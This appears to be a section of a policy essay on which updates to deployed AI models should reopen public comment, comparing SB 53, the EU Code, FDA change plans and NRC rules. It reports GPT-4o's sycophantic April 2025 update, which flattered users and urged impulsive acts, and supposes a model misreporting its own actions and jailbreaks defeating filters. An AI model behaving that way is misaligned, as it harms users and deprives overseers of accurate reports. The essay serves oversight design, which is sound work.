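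The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt. Behaviour can also change by accident. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced several weeks of worse answers from Claude to bugs in the systems that run its models. One bug affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

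### Fixed versions and moving names

Businesses that use a model through an API can often choose a fixed version, which the developer promises not to retrain. In OpenAI's API, for example, "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is a fixed version. The shorter name "gpt-4o" points to whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to it, so the model can change even when a customer's software doesn't. People who use ChatGPT get whatever version OpenAI is running that day.

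A comment on a fixed version is much easier to check, because the company can repeat the test on the same weights months later. But safeguards and system prompts can change even when the weights don't. When Claude Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July 2026, it had the same name but a new safety filter. A researcher who had found a jailbreak in June might have been unable to repeat it in July. The docket's dated list of versions should therefore include changes to safeguards and system prompts.

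### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A rule that covers only the changes a company considers large would have missed one of the best-documented failures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

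OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. During reinforcement learning, a model learns to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals. One of the changes added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

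OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not told its testers to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI launched the update, giving more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions.

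| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and its release notes included too little detail about the changes. A rule requiring comment only on changes that OpenAI considered material would not have covered this update. Even if OpenAI had opened a 14-day comment window on the first day, the model would have been withdrawn nine days before the window closed.

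One lesson OpenAI drew afterwards was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also said it would block launches over behaviour problems such as deception, even when it could not measure them precisely.

That is a good reason to log every update, but reopening comment for each one would be unworkable. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks, so the 120-day procedures would have overlapped continually. The repair also required two more changes, the new system prompt and the return to the older version, and waiting for comments on those would have left people with the worse model. A company should be free to tighten safeguards immediately, or to go back to a version that has already been through comment.

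### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can check a company's log of changes by giving the model the same questions on different dates. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when told to. GPT-4 also answered only 5 percent of a set of sensitive questions in June, down from 21 percent in March.

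Some of the differences were less serious than they looked. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could easily delete the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would have failed. Both models are now long out of date, but the measurements show that a safety finding from March could have been wrong by June for a product with the same name.

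Later methods are more sensitive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compared answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta published. Eleven services gave a measurably different range of answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method, which requests a single token, roughly a word or part of one, and records the probabilities the model assigns to the possible choices. By averaging these over repeated requests, the researchers could detect a single step of further training.

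This cheaper method works only if the API reveals the probabilities, and many don't. For a closed model, researchers must also have saved results from before the change. Neither method shows whether a change is dangerous, and both might miss a loosened filter unless the test questions were close to what it blocks. Outside detection is therefore better for catching companies that leave updates out of their logs than for deciding which updates deserve comment.

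### One model sold as two products

Even a complete log does not determine what people should comment on. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic announced two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

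If each set of weights had its own comment period, Anthropic would open one docket for both Mythos and Fable. If each product had its own, many people would have to make the same point twice. For example, if a Mythos user found that the model misreported its own actions, the fault would probably come from training and affect Fable too. Other comments would concern only one product, such as a report of a jailbreak that defeats Fable's biology filter or a complaint that Anthropic approves Mythos applicants carelessly.

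The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, offers a sensible way to handle this. Its glossary treats versions with different safeguards or tools as versions of the same model. When a company assesses the model's risks, it must consider these versions together, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those many people use. Its report must also describe how the safeguards and risks differ between versions.

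A comment procedure could keep one docket for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with a separate safety finding for each. Each finding should cover a particular combination of weights, safeguards, tools and permitted users. If Anthropic opened Mythos to everyone without changing the weights, its reasons for thinking the product safe would no longer apply.

### Four tests for a material change

Existing laws and codes offer several ways to decide which changes matter. Each identifies changes that require further action from a company, though none was written for public comment on AI models.

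California mostly lets companies decide which changes to a model require a new report. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase. Large developers define it themselves in their safety frameworks, while smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a definition.

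This lets a company fit the definition to its products, and people could comment on that definition once, along with the rest of the framework. But if two companies made the same update, it's possible that only one of them would publish a report. The required risk summaries also cover only catastrophic risks, so even if the GPT-4o update had triggered a report, that report might not have mentioned sycophancy.

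Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the EU Code must explain in a "Model Report" why the risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation per answer, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. They also include serious incidents, new ways of using the model, and better tests that cast doubt on the old results.

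If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this process applies before a "significant update" as well as before a new release. The report goes to the EU's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, so commenters would need more information than the Code now gives them.

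A manufacturer applying to the FDA to sell a medical device that uses AI can get future changes approved in advance by including a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change it covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need one.

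The FDA published its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), 20 months after the draft, and replaced it with a new version in August 2025. A typical software update takes much less time, but an AI company could accept a similar delay for the plan itself, because each later update that fitted the plan could go ahead at once. For instance, it could take comments on a plan to retrain its model every month, with a list of tests that each version must pass. The weakness is that commenters and the company have to think of the right tests beforehand, and a plan without a test for sycophancy would have let the GPT-4o update through.

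American nuclear plants follow a rule based on how much a change adds to risk. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator needs the NRC's prior approval for a change to a plant only if it would alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence or meet any of eight criteria. Four of these cover "more than minimal" increases in the likelihood or consequences of accidents or equipment failures. Three cover changes that could cause a new type of accident, make important equipment fail with a different result, or breach or alter a design limit on the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last covers changes to the methods the operator used to show the plant was safe.

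The NRC explained the word "minimal" when it adopted these criteria in the Federal Register (1999). The older rule required review if a change might increase risk at all, which burdened operators without a clear safety benefit. For radiation doses after an accident, an increase now generally counts as minimal if it uses no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current estimate and the legal limit, so the allowed increase shrinks as the estimate approaches the limit. If the estimated dose to control-room staff is 4 rem and the limit is 5, an increase of 0.1 rem is minimal, but one of 0.5 rem needs approval. A stricter guideline may apply to some accidents.

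### The same five updates under each test

The differences are easier to see with an invented example. Suppose a company's safety case makes three claims about a model:

- It asks permission before deleting a user's files.
- It succeeds at no more than 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The latest score is 30 percent.
- Its filters let through no more than 5 percent of harmful hacking requests. The latest figure is 1 percent.

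Under SB 53, the company has chosen to treat a model as substantially modified if its hacking score rises by at least ten percentage points. It also has an approved FDA-style change plan. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to adjust its tone and to use up to ten times as much computation per answer, provided the model still meets all three claims. The table shows whether each update would reopen comment if AI regulators used these tests to decide.

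| Update | SB 53 | EU Code | FDA-style plan | Nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining makes the model friendlier, but also more likely to endorse users' delusions, which the company doesn't test for | No | Not until the company learns of the problem | No | No |
| A new line in the system prompt stops the model asking before it deletes files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A looser filter lets through 1.6 percent of harmful hacking requests | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
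| A new tool lets the model make payments from users' bank accounts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten times more computation per answer raises the hacking score to 45 percent | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |

The SB 53 column depends on a definition that the company wrote. If the company had counted any new tool or weaker safeguard as a substantial modification, four of the five answers would be yes. Commenters would therefore need to examine that definition before the company started relying on it.

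The other three tests give different results for the looser filter. The filter still performs far better than the safety case requires, so the argument for release remains sound and the EU Code probably doesn't require an update. Under the nuclear rule, the company could use only a tenth of the remaining four percentage points, or 0.4 points, and the increase was 0.6. The FDA-style plan doesn't cover changes to filters, so the size of this one doesn't matter.

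The extra computation makes the model much better at hacking, but the FDA-style plan allows the change without reopening comment because the public has already had a chance to object to both the tenfold increase and the 50 percent limit. This is reasonable if commenters understood what a score of 45 percent would mean. If later research showed that a model with that score could do serious damage, the EU Code would still require the company to reconsider.

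No test catches the friendlier model in time, because all of them rely on what the company knows when it makes the update. The EU Code does best, since it also applies to problems the company finds later. But the company would have to update its report only if it had treated harm to users' mental health as one of the large-scale risks the Code covers. An open docket is a better safeguard in cases like this, because users who notice the problem can object without waiting for the company to classify the update as material.

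A company can also change how it tests a model without changing the model itself. Suppose it replaces the human experts who grade its hacking tasks with an AI grader, and the score falls from 45 percent to 35. Under the nuclear rule, the company would need approval for the new method unless the results were "essentially the same" or stricter, or the regulator had already approved that method for the purpose. This would prevent the company from making a model look safer by measuring it differently. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing the requirement for operators that use an approved process to validate their methods.

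The other kind of change happens outside the company. Under the EU Code, an incident involving a similar model can be a reason to update a report, even if another company made that model. If the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension also worked on other models, as Anthropic officials said, it might have given several companies a reason to reconsider their safety findings, even though none had changed anything.

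### How small changes add up

A company could transform a model through a long series of minor updates, none of which would reopen comment on its own. The nuclear rule allows the same thing for plants because operators compare each change with the plant as it is now, instead of the plant the NRC originally licensed.

In the invented example, the filter let through 1 percent of harmful requests when comment closed, and the limit is 5 percent. An update that used exactly a tenth of the remaining gap would raise the figure to 1.4 percent. The gap would then be 3.6 points, so the next update could add 0.36. After *n* such updates, the gap would be 4 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> points. After seven, the filter would let through about 3.1 percent of harmful requests, about three times the original rate, without the company ever having to reopen comment.

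Random variation in test results makes this harder to notice. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 percent to 1.4 percent, the company would need to try about 12,000 harmful requests on each version. With a smaller test, the difference might look like noise. The guidance the NRC endorsed in 1999 lets operators disregard an increase if the uncertainties are too great to conclude that the risk has changed. An AI company that applied the same principle could honestly disregard all seven updates.

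The solution is to compare each update with both the previous version and the version that last went through comment. If comment reopened whenever the total increase since the last comment period exceeded 0.4 points, the second update would reopen it. Comparing with the older version also makes a large cumulative change easier to detect. About 700 requests per version would be enough to distinguish 3.1 percent from 1 percent with the same reliability.

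Changes made together can also interact, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. A company that assessed each change separately might conclude that all were harmless, so it should test the combined version that people will use, including its system prompt, tools and filters.

Regular reviews would catch some of what these comparisons miss. The EU Code requires an updated report at least every six months, but only for a company's most capable models, and it allows exceptions, including one for a company that will release a more capable model in less than a month. At its median pace, Anthropic would release about four more models in six months, so an older model could stop being among its most capable before the first review was due. Businesses might still be using that model for another six months or more. A better rule for public comment would be to review every model that remains in service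 and has changed since the last comment period, whether or not it has a successor.

The nuclear rule also requires operators to write down why each change doesn't need approval. They can wait up to 24 months to send the NRC a summary, which would be far too slow for AI. An AI company could post a short explanation in the docket on the day of each update, leaving out details that would help attackers. Anyone who thought the company had wrongly classified a change as minor could challenge the decision, and an outside reviewer could order the company to reopen comment.

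A company could reopen comment only on the claims that a change affects. If a new payments tool undermined its claims about unauthorised actions, for example, the company could take comments on those claims for two or three weeks without reopening its findings on biological weapons. New weights or extensive retraining would need a longer comment period because they can affect almost every claim in a safety case.
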